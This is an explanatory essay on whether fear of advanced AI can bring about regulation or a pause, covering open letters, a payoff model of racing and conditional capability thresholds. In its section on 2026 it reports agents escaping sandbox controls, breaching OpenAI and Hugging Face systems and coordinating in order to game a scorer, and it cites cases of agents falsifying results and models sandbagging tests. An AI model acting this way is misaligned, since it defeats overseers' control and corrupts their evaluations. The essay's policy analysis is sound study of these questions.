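# Shared Fear of Advanced AI as a Basis for Regulation or a Pause

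## What is proposed, and what people fear

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, do most of that work. Several of them aim to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that would greatly outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Since 2023, a growing number of scientists and politicians, and more recently heads of the companies themselves, have asked governments to slow this work, regulate it or stop part of it.

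Some people argue that fear of advanced AI has spread so widely, among the public and among powerful people who could lose their own position to it, that it can bring about binding regulation or even a halt to development. Critics answer that fear fades, that it produces bad rules which remain in force, or that rivalry and money outweigh it. Whether the fear is justified is a separate question. Legislatures can fail to act on a well-founded fear or act on an exaggerated one, so evidence about the dangers of AI can't settle this political dispute by itself.

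### Four kinds of restraint

People who want AI "slowed" or "stopped" can mean quite different things by it.

Binding regulation allows development to continue under rules that have the force of law and carry penalties for breaking them. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for such rules in a long essay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that they include risk assessments, mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties they license, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic's training delay, of at least six weeks, is voluntary, and the company alone decides when it ends. In a passage that appears in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei argues that voluntary measures are not enough and that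 only law can make every company comply.

A pause is an enforced halt to developing AI systems above some level of capability, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. The best-known demand for one is the March 2023 open letter, whose signatories called for a six-month pause.

A conditional pause starts only when developers reach an agreed trigger, such as a dangerous test result. Amodei's essay also proposes one, in which the government would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds. As Diario TI noted in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the essay gives no values for them, so nobody can yet tell how much the proposal would restrain developers. Amodei also writes that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable",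 but there he is rejecting a general halt, and he still wants the government to be able to stop particular models.

A prohibition forbids a kind of system outright. The leading example is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which closely resembles a pause without an end date because its signatories name conditions for lifting the ban. One difference is that a pause interrupts work already under way, while this prohibition concerns a system that does not exist. A more important difference is the burden of proof, since a conditional pause lets developers carry on until somebody finds a danger, whereas the prohibition stops anyone from building superintelligence until scientists are satisfied that it is safe. Some legislators would go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has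 a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently.

### From six months to an open-ended ban

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the first of these demands on 22 March 2023. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. (Training is the stage at which a model acquires its abilities from data.) The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include all key actors. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, the laboratories were to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit.

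The Future of Life Institute asked for less than is commonly believed. Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, explains that the institute was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market. The letter has 31,810 signatures, but no major laboratory paused.

Two more letters followed in 2023. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, gathered signatures for a single sentence acknowledging a risk of extinction from AI, with no specific measure proposed. In October, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, issued a joint letter in support of AI licensing that combined three American policies to address both present and future harms.

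The Future of Life Institute's later *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the work. It doesn't specify how to measure either condition, so a government that adopted the text would have to decide which scientists count and how large a share of the public is enough. The second condition is unusual because it gives public fear a formal place in the rule. Even if scientists agreed, an unwilling public could keep the ban in force.

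Signature counts differ between the institute's pages, with 71,390 on the Statement's site and 134,015 on the institute's list of letters. The range of signatories is probably more informative than the number. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety pointed to five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and public figures from both left and right. A likely reason for this breadth is that most signatories would give up nothing at present under the Statement. It would not affect any product that people now use, whereas the 2023 letter would have stopped the next round of training.

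In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of automated AI development, tools the world currently "lacks", according to the letter as quoted in Fortune (2026). The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. Their request is smaller than the one in the 2023 letter or the Statement, and they are much more closely involved in AI development.

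### Six fears and their remedies

The Statement's preamble lists economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties, national security risks and extinction in one sentence, and the Statement proposes one remedy for all of them. But people who are alarmed about AI may fear different things on this list, so they may not want the same law.

The first fear is extinction. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, argues that a superintelligence built with current methods and current understanding would go catastrophically wrong. If he is right, testing the finished system would be too late, and a single builder anywhere could cause the catastrophe. Liability and fines would not help, because nobody would be left to sue. Preventing this harm would require a prohibition, or a pause until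 the necessary understanding exists, in every country with the means to build such a system.

People could lose control of AI and survive, but loss of control is often grouped with extinction because most accounts of extinction begin with a system that nobody can control. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned against a "handover" of society to AI, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The same month, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said that even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose aims match those of people, may be beyond control if it is vastly beyond understanding, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

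In response to the same fear, Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors, except in safety work. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Both of these remedies let development continue. People who think that control, once lost, cannot be regained will find them too weak and will support the prohibition.

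The fear of misuse is that people will tell a working, obedient AI system to attack a computer network or help make a biological weapon. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism separately from loss of control. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the danger depends on what safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. That favors binding regulation that requires tests before release, safeguards in the model and limits on who may use it. A pause would keep the danger from growing, but every existing model would remain available.

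Much the same goes for jobs. The 2023 signatories asked whether humanity should "automate away all the jobs", yet their pause would not have affected the systems already in offices. A pause buys time, but the remedies lie in labour law, taxation and support for people out of work. The signatories asked separately for well-resourced institutions to cope with economic disruption. Unions have since joined the wider coalition. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, alongside the campaign group Pause AI, which wants frontier development halted. These groups can endorse the same declaration and still want different bills.

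Fear of concentrated power can conflict with the other remedies. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, regards "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger, because he expects AI to mediate all the information people receive. Anyone who shares that view will want competition law, wide access and open models, which anybody can download and run. To them, a licensing system that keeps powerful models in a few trusted hands looks like the harm they fear, even though it is a sensible measure against misuse. TVW also reports that some sceptics suspect talk of doomsday will lead to rules that favour the largest companies. The largest companies express the fear of concentrated power too. OpenAI has written that no single actor or small set of actors should be able to dominate the rest, and Altman has complained, as SiliconANGLE reported, of people so nervous about losing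 control of AI that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety".

People who live near data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, object to their noise, heavy water use and effect on electricity bills. Neither the 2023 letter nor the Statement mentions these local harms. Planning boards and utility regulators can deal with them, but a treaty on superintelligence would not. A county that rejects a data center may slow the company a little, but the company can look for another county.

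A coalition that draws on all six fears will therefore agree that there is cause for alarm well before it agrees on a law. Only the fear of extinction and the more pessimistic version of the fear of losing control lead directly to calls for a halt.

### Which fears are fears of losing power

Elites, in this debate, are people with unusual power over decisions: heads of government, legislators, military leaders, company executives, major investors and leading scientists. Extinction threatens them as much as it threatens everyone else, while job loss and local harm mostly fall on other people. For elites, the fear of losing control of AI is a fear of losing their own power to a machine, and people who command an army, a ministry or a company have the most power to lose.

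Rulers also fear concentrated power, because a rival firm or state may end up owning the system that matters. That fear gives them a reason to build it first, whereas fear of the machine itself gives them a reason to stop everyone, themselves included. One person can hold both fears. Amodei asks for a government power to halt models and, in the same essay, insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

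### Why fear rose in 2026

The events of 2026 mainly fed the fear of losing control of AI, because AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools) broke into real computer systems. In July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, the models got around the controls that should have kept them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called this a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, but added that the models had been running under reduced safeguards. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to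 isolate them from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how an automated scorer would grade them. The attack is therefore good evidence that developers can lose control of their systems over something trivial, but much weaker evidence that machines are hostile to people. According to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own technical report recorded several earlier warnings that the company failed to act on. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has counted 44 cases across the major developers in which agents escaped a test environment, falsified their results or did something their users had not wanted, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The agents' messages had reached national politics by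 3 September, when Sanders (2026) quoted them at the start of his call for a pause, *Pause AI Development NOW*.

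## The case that shared fear can carry a pause

People who think that fear can bring about a pause appeal to self-interest. They argue that an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm everyone, including those who build it and those who govern, so the powerful and the public have the same interest in stopping it. In their view, once both groups feel the danger for themselves, they can agree to stop.

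### A loss that nobody escapes

Wealth protects people from most disasters, but A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist, argues that it would not protect them from a superintelligence trying to wipe out humanity. A billionaire in a bunker would still need food, filtered air and people to repair the machinery, and the system could find him anyway. This argument applies only to extinction, or to a loss of control bad enough to ruin the powerful too, so it gives executives no reason to side with people who worry about work or electricity bills.

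Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the fullest case that shared fear can carry a pause in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They and their colleague Aaron Scher expect present AI methods to end in catastrophe, whoever builds the system. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that leaders who understood this danger would join a treaty and help enforce it "out of fear for their own lives". Miotti (2026) likewise holds in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

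Yudkowsky and Soares take North Korea as a hard case. It built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, yet it has never used them on its enemies, because its leaders understand that nobody would win. The comparison probably understates their argument. A government can gain from keeping a bomb for decades, but in their view nobody could harness a superintelligence, so there is nothing to gain by owning one.

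Many people doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence, or have never absorbed the idea. Lawfare sets out why Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to happen: some executives say they plan to build one, AI systems could automate AI research, and no law of physics forbids it. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* suggests that most people are calmer than Yudkowsky because they don't believe anyone can or will build it, not because they are convinced it would be safe. If so, fear could rise quickly once superintelligence looks feasible. A few people in the field accept the danger but don't see the outcome as a loss. In If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be so bad if AI replaced humanity. An appeal to survival would not persuade someone who thinks that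 way, though Yudkowsky and Soares regard such people as rare.

### From a shared interest to an agreement

Some advocates see the people building frontier AI as mistaken rather than as enemies. They argue that the head of OpenAI would die with everyone else if superintelligence went wrong and would get much the same good life as everyone else if it went well, so he gains nothing from his position and needs someone to explain this to him. The claim about the good outcome is doubtful, because whoever controls the first obedient superintelligence could end up with more power than anyone has ever had. But the shared risk of death may be enough to support a pause, since people who disagree completely about what a good future looks like can still agree that they do not want to die. A joint ban would therefore require less agreement between rival powers than a joint project to build superintelligence.

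Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei are among those who warn of a huge, imminent risk from AI while racing towards it. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026) asks whether a joint pause would really fail to happen if those four talked and decided they wanted one. Would they be unable to win over the other people they needed, or to work out how to police it? China's leader would also have to take part, and she asks what the obstacle would be. Would he refuse to talk to them, or do they have nothing he wants?

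Grace doesn't answer these questions, but they are useful for pressing people who call coordination impossible to say which step fails. Her list leaves out Meta, so somewhat more people would have to agree than she implies.

One reader replied that fear was missing. Without a popular movement strong enough to challenge the powerful, the reader wrote, a pause would require the powerful themselves to fear what they were unleashing. The reader didn't expect a pause to happen, but found a little hope in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that Mythos had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software, and the news jolted the Trump administration into acting as gatekeeper for the industry.

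Altman is a clearer case of someone feeling the danger. He called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and said it forced OpenAI to pause training of its own models. He also told reporters that pacing AI as it grows more capable is "in everyone's interest". Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, as Fortune reported. In September Pachocki wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That is very nearly the third step of the argument, and Pachocki could act on it. Altman's pause is decent evidence that fear can make an executive stop for a while, but it covered only one company, which had just lost control of its own agents, so it is weak evidence that he could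 reach an agreement with his rivals.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how fear changes the incentives. Two sides, which could be companies or governments, each choose to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 0. If either races, there is a probability *d* of a catastrophe in which each side loses 100. If there is no catastrophe, a side that races alone gets 10 and the side that paused gets −5. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each gets 2. The table gives one side's average result, including the chance of catastrophe.

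| Choices | Average result | If *d* = 5% | If *d* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the other pauses | 10 − 110*d* | +4.5 | −12 |
| It pauses, the other races | −5 − 95*d* | −9.75 | −24 |
| Both race | 2 − 102*d* | −3.1 | −18.4 |

Suppose a side expects the other to pause. Racing beats pausing as long as 10(1 − *d*) − 100*d* is greater than 0, which means as long as *d* is below 1/11, or about 9%. At a risk of 5%, each side would therefore race even against a rival that had stopped. Both do so, and both get −3.1 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both of them worse off. (Below about 2%, both sides actually do better by racing together than by pausing together, so there is no dilemma.)

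Above 9%, a side can no longer expect to gain by cheating. At 20%, a side that breaks the pause can expect a payoff of −12. Neither side needs to be honest or public-spirited to keep the agreement, because breaking it would hurt the side that cheats too.

Now suppose that one side expects the other to race. At 20%, it gets −24 by pausing and −18.4 by racing, so it races too. Pausing alone wouldn't prevent the catastrophe, and would leave it behind if no catastrophe happened. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, in which each side prefers that both pause, but will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. Both a joint pause and a race are stable in such a game. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race between states to build superintelligence in the same way and calls it a trust dilemma.

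Fear still helps at this stage because it reduces the trust required. With *d* at 10%, a side should pause only if it thinks the other is at least 86% likely to pause. That threshold falls to 32% when *d* is 20%, and to 7% when *d* is 50%. Two very frightened governments could therefore keep to a pause with little trust in each other.

### Which assumptions do the work

The 9% threshold depends on the size of the prize relative to the loss. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to about 1%. If the prize were 50 instead of 10, it would rise to 33%. This is awkward for campaigners, because a warning can raise estimates of the prize as well as the danger. A machine that could topple governments within hours sounds like a catastrophe, but to a defence ministry it also sounds like a weapon to get first. Suppose such a warning raises a minister's estimate of *d* from 5%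 to 20% and his estimate of the prize from 10 to 50. He is far more frightened than before, but he still wants to race because 20% is below the new threshold of 33%.

Katzke and Futerman use the same connection to argue against racing. The belief that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage is a main reason to build it first. But if that belief is true, they argue, the race itself raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of superintelligence.

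The example sets the loss from being left behind at 5, far below the 100 it assigns to catastrophe. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, sees that loss as much greater. "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," he said of China, as Axios reported. Suppose the loss from being left behind is also 100. The temptation to cheat still disappears at a 9% risk of catastrophe, but at a 20% risk each side must be 87% sure that the other will pause, up from 32%. Bessent also expects China to race, which further weakens the case for pausing from his point of view. Verification could change that expectation, but it wouldn't make falling behind any less frightening.

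In the example, a side that races alone is also certain to win if it survives. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes the chance that a state could cheat and still lose the race. If the risk of doom is at least 10% and the value of winning is limited, a state would need to believe it had three-to-one odds of winning before cheating looked rational. That makes a pause easier to keep than the example suggests.

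A less obvious assumption is that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that a hurried race between two sides carries a 20% risk, while one side working alone carries a 10% risk. Then each side does better to pause whatever the other does, and neither needs to trust the other. But if a side working alone could bring the risk down to 5%, the temptation to cheat would return, and one side would probably race while the other stood aside.

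Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a fuller model of a race between two states. They fix the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15% and vary how bad the catastrophe would be, how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. When the two states are almost level and value winning above safety, both race. If the catastrophe would be bad enough, both prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other. If it would be even worse, both pause even without that trust.

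They also find an outcome that the example can't produce, because its two sides are equal. The leading state, afraid of catastrophe and confident of its position, decides to pause, while the state behind sees its chance and races. Fear in the leading state would then not help unless the other state was also afraid. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence. Its main result, that self-interest can favour a moratorium, doesn't depend on their politics. The model can't determine whether governments see the catastrophe as bad enough, which is a factual question.

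David Tan (2025) makes the most direct challenge in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that in a race already under way, the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on anyone's decision to race. In the example, if the other side is going to race, a side's expected loss from catastrophe is 100*d* whether it races or pauses, so that term cancels out. That leaves 2(1 − *d*) for racing and −5(1 − *d*) for pausing, so racing is better at any risk short of certainty. It would still be better if the loss from catastrophe were a million instead of 100. Tan concludes that "warning shots", disasters that fall short of extinction, would not deter the race either.

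Tan and Roussel's group disagree more about the starting point than about the mathematics. Tan assumes the rival is racing, while Roussel and colleagues let both states choose. Tan draws the same contrast between his model and an earlier one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states decide before the race begins and joint restraint is stable if the risk is high enough. If Tan is right about where things stand in 2026, more fear will achieve nothing until each side is persuaded that the other might stop.

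One of his remedies is for the winner to share the gains. A government that was sure of its share would have much less to fear from coming second. In the example, if a lone winner had to split the gains so that each side got 2.5, pausing would be the better choice at any risk above about 2.4%, even against a rival that raced.

### When one side is more afraid than the other

So far both sides have agreed on *d*. Suppose instead that one government puts it at 30% and the other at 5%. The second will race whatever the first does, because 5% is below the threshold. Knowing this, the first expects a payoff of −33.5 if it pauses alone and −28.6 if it races. It therefore races too, even though it thinks there is a 30% chance that the result will destroy it.

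A race can also start when both governments are afraid. If each puts the risk at 20% but believes the other puts it at 5%, each expects a race and joins it. Fear can therefore support an agreement only if each side knows that the other is afraid too. A leader who hides his alarm to look strong makes a race more likely, and public statements like Pachocki's may do some good even when no policy follows.

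Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. In If Anyone Builds It, they concede that a state might be reckless enough to gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. With those payoffs, gambling is the state's best choice rather than a reckless one.

They answer that the true risk is far higher and that leaders can learn this, since the argument isn't hard to follow. They add that if one leader never accepts it, a coalition of frightened powers can change his incentives by making clear that it would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its members' lives and respond with military force if necessary. In the example, a penalty that cuts the prize for racing alone from 10 to 4 lowers the threshold from 9% to just under 4%. A government that puts the risk at 5% would then rather pause with the others, without changing its mind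 about the danger. So a pause doesn't require everyone to be equally afraid, if the frightened side is strong enough to punish the rest and the rest believe that it will.

### Borrowed power

Another reply to Grace used a distinction from Samo Burja, a writer on institutions, between owned power, which its holder keeps whatever others think of him, and borrowed power, which lasts only as long as others keep lending it. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis hold borrowed power, according to the reply, because investors, staff and partners may support them only while their companies keep making progress in AI. Musk owns more of his power, but he still needs capital from people who expect growth. Xi Jinping's power probably depends least on frontier AI.

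This changes the value of a pause for the person deciding. The example gave a joint pause a value of 0, but a chief executive who would lose investors and standing in one might put it at −4. He would then break the pause at any risk below about 13%, instead of 9%. The change is modest, and a large enough fear still outweighs it. More seriously, he may not be free to choose. If he stops and his backers are not afraid, they can replace him with somebody who will carry on. The fear therefore has to reach the many lenders too. Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the stock market is in the AI trade and that a third of American wealth depends on the same shares.

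A defender of the argument can reply that borrowed power explains why executives ask governments to stop everyone. A chief executive who can't safely pause alone loses much less if the law stops all his competitors on the same day, because his investors then have no faster company to move to. David Krueger, an AI researcher, described something like this in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, available on openparliament.ca. He said the executives are "desperate" because they are a few years from building something that scares them. He also said they want something to step in and defuse the race but generally don't believe it is possible.

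Executives' public support for regulation may be insincere. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that technology companies have long paid lobbyists to oppose what they support in public. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. An executive who wanted the law to make the decision for him would have little reason to fight a requirement as mild as an audit. Lobbying against audits doesn't prove that he would oppose a pause binding on everyone, but it is a reason to give his speeches less weight.

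Heads of government don't depend on AI investors in the same way, so the argument should work better for them. They may have their own reason to block a technology that could reduce their power, an incentive Acemoglu and Robinson call the replacement effect.

### People who underrate the danger

Another difficulty, which Yudkowsky and Soares raise in If Anyone Builds It, is that the people who run AI companies are the ones who convinced themselves that building advanced AI would be fine. They write that the people who already worried in 2015 that a superintelligence would be very hard to align did not found OpenAI. Founders also tend to be optimistic about their own projects. If a hundred people judge the same danger and only the calmest few start companies, those companies' leaders will underrate it, even if the hundred were right on average.

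The selection may continue after the companies are founded. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race towards uncontrollable systems. Resignations like his can alarm the public, but they also leave the decisions to people who are less afraid.

However, insiders' public estimates of the risk are not low. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, once answered a question about extinction with "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." The first two estimates and most of Legg's range are above the 9% threshold in the example. That threshold is invented, so the comparison proves nothing about insiders'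 real incentives, but it suggests that they don't keep racing because their stated estimates are low.

Expecting others to race would explain it, and Musk has given this reason himself. He decided that AI development was happening whether he took part or not, and that he would rather be "a participant" than a spectator. Tan's cancellation also applies to a single engineer, who can reason as Musk did that if he resigns, somebody else will build the technology, so he may as well take the salary.

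Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many executives don't fully believe their own risk estimates. Bridge engineers aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, and they argue that nobody who really felt a 10% risk to everyone alive could mention it as calmly as AI executives do. They add that anyone who dreaded both the race and a Chinese victory would at least have suggested a treaty. That complaint was fair in 2025 but has since lost some of its force, because Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause in June 2026, and Amodei and Pachocki signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter the following month. Altman's remark about the Hugging Face attack supports their suspicion about what executives believe, since he had warned about superhuman AI for more than a decade before a breach affected him "viscerally".

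## The case for using fear to win conditional rules

A joint pause depends on rivals trusting one another, and some people who fear advanced AI doubt that such trust will come in time. They would use public and elite concern to win less demanding measures: rules that apply now, outside monitoring of AI companies, and the legal and technical means to pause if certain conditions are met.

Such a law should be easier to pass than an immediate pause, because a developer below the trigger can continue everything it is doing today. It also appeals to people who oppose an immediate pause but agree that nobody should build a system that tests have shown to be very dangerous. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to pause based on such tests, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The experts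 agreed on less than this figure suggests, because those who would stop at very different points could all accept the word "sufficiently".

The other attraction of conditional rules is their timing. Researchers learn more about controlling dangerous systems from models that resemble those systems, so a month of pause should be more useful later than earlier. This is Amodei's reason for thinking a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

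People who expect the first uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone will find a late pause reckless, because it means stopping just short of a danger point that nobody can locate. Legislators could set the trigger early, while the systems are still fairly weak. They would have to write the rule even earlier, since laws take months or years to pass and treaties often take longer. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argue for preparing on these grounds. They are unsure how serious the danger is, so they look for measures that would do little harm if it turned out to be overblown.

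### From test to resumption

Suppose a law forbids further training of any model that can copy itself to other computers and keep itself running there. An evaluator would first have to test for that ability, perhaps by splitting it into ten subtasks, such as renting a server, and having the model attempt each one many times. The test may underestimate the model's ability if the evaluator gives it poor tools, or if the model detects the test and holds back. A test just before release also comes too late for a model that the company has been using internally for months, so Amodei wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, as Diario TI reports. Even then, the testing itself can cause an accident, as it did in the Hugging Face attack.

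Somebody must then choose the threshold. Say the law sets it at 80% reliability on each of the ten subtasks. If the model needs all ten and its failures are independent, it completes the chain about 11% of the time (0.8^10). One copy would usually fail, but out of a thousand copies about 107 would succeed. A threshold that looks cautious for a single copy may therefore be far too high for many copies.

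The threshold also has to allow for progress between tests. In a hypothetical case where an ability doubles every four months and the evaluator tests every six, the ability grows by a factor of about 2.8 between tests. Regulators would then have to set the threshold at roughly a third of the level they consider dangerous. With monthly tests, they could set it at 84% of that level. The same relation holds for any steady growth. More frequent testing lets a government allow more development at the same level of safety, which is a good argument for putting political effort into monitoring first.

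A company that wants a high threshold can ask for more evidence of harm. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect dangers that are new or hard to measure. They point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded. They propose that governments first require companies to look for risks and document them, so that lack of evidence stops being a reason to wait.

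A conditional rule needs a trigger that stops the work when a model crosses the threshold. This is the step that people under commercial pressure are most likely to undermine. A company can rerun the test with small changes until the model passes, and an official with discretion may hesitate to halt a project worth billions. If the trigger stops only the company that found the danger, its competitors overtake it, so every company has a reason to use lenient tests. Stopping all developers at a similar level removes much of that incentive, but it also halts companies that have done nothing wrong because of another company's result.

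During the pause, the developer must put a required safeguard in place. For misuse, the safeguard may be fairly concrete, such as protecting the model from theft or making it refuse certain requests. For loss of control, experts don't agree on what would be enough. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) gives an example of safeguards tied to a trigger. Once AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development, developers should, among other things, thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents inside the company that egregiously misuse its computing power. The first requirement becomes harder to meet as the agents take over more of the work, and this is arguably intended.

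Whether work resumes after a pause depends heavily on what the rule does by default. If the developer must prove its model safe, work stays stopped until it does, so the pause may never end. Under the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for self-improvement, work restarts unless an agency extends the wait, which could happen before anyone has solved the problem. Chips would keep improving under either rule unless the law covered them too, so developers might make a sudden jump when they restarted. Pressure to restart would also grow as developers outside the rule caught up.

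### What the employees asked for

"Pacing the Frontier" calls for governments to have the means for steps like these before they need them. Its operative text, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, argues that AI that automates AI research may advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Society may then need "the option to buy time", but no company or country wants to slow down alone, so the letter appeals to the American government.

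The letter commits neither its signatories nor their employers to anything, and it contains no threshold, deadline or penalty. The signatories wanted tools for slowing development "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not say who would decide when it was. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI helped shape the wording, which may explain why the request was so easy for a company to support.

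That modesty helped the letter attract powerful signatories. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark alongside Amodei. But *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. They did so even though OpenAI and Anthropic publicly endorsed the letter's request.

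In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI made almost the reverse request. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the laboratories to work together and described coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Employees had asked the government for the means to slow down, while legislators who had already passed laws were asking companies to do it themselves. Both requests were reasonable, since companies can move faster than legislatures and only legislatures can compel a company that refuses. But together they can leave companies and legislatures each waiting for the other to act.

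### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Amodei accepted that a company could begin slowing down alone. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

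His first step is to place outside evaluators inside each frontier company. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. The second step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of that coordination is legally difficult, so it needs government support. In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

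In September, only the first of Amodei's three steps committed anyone to anything. Anthropic adopted it voluntarily and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training, and his three steps included no test result that would stop a company. He proposed legally binding capability thresholds later, in the November sequel.

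Musk also supported the call, but he expected research to continue while companies held back new capabilities from the public. That might reduce misuse, but it would do nothing about the danger that worries Amodei most, which is AI systems building their successors. That work happens inside the company, whether or not the public can use the systems.

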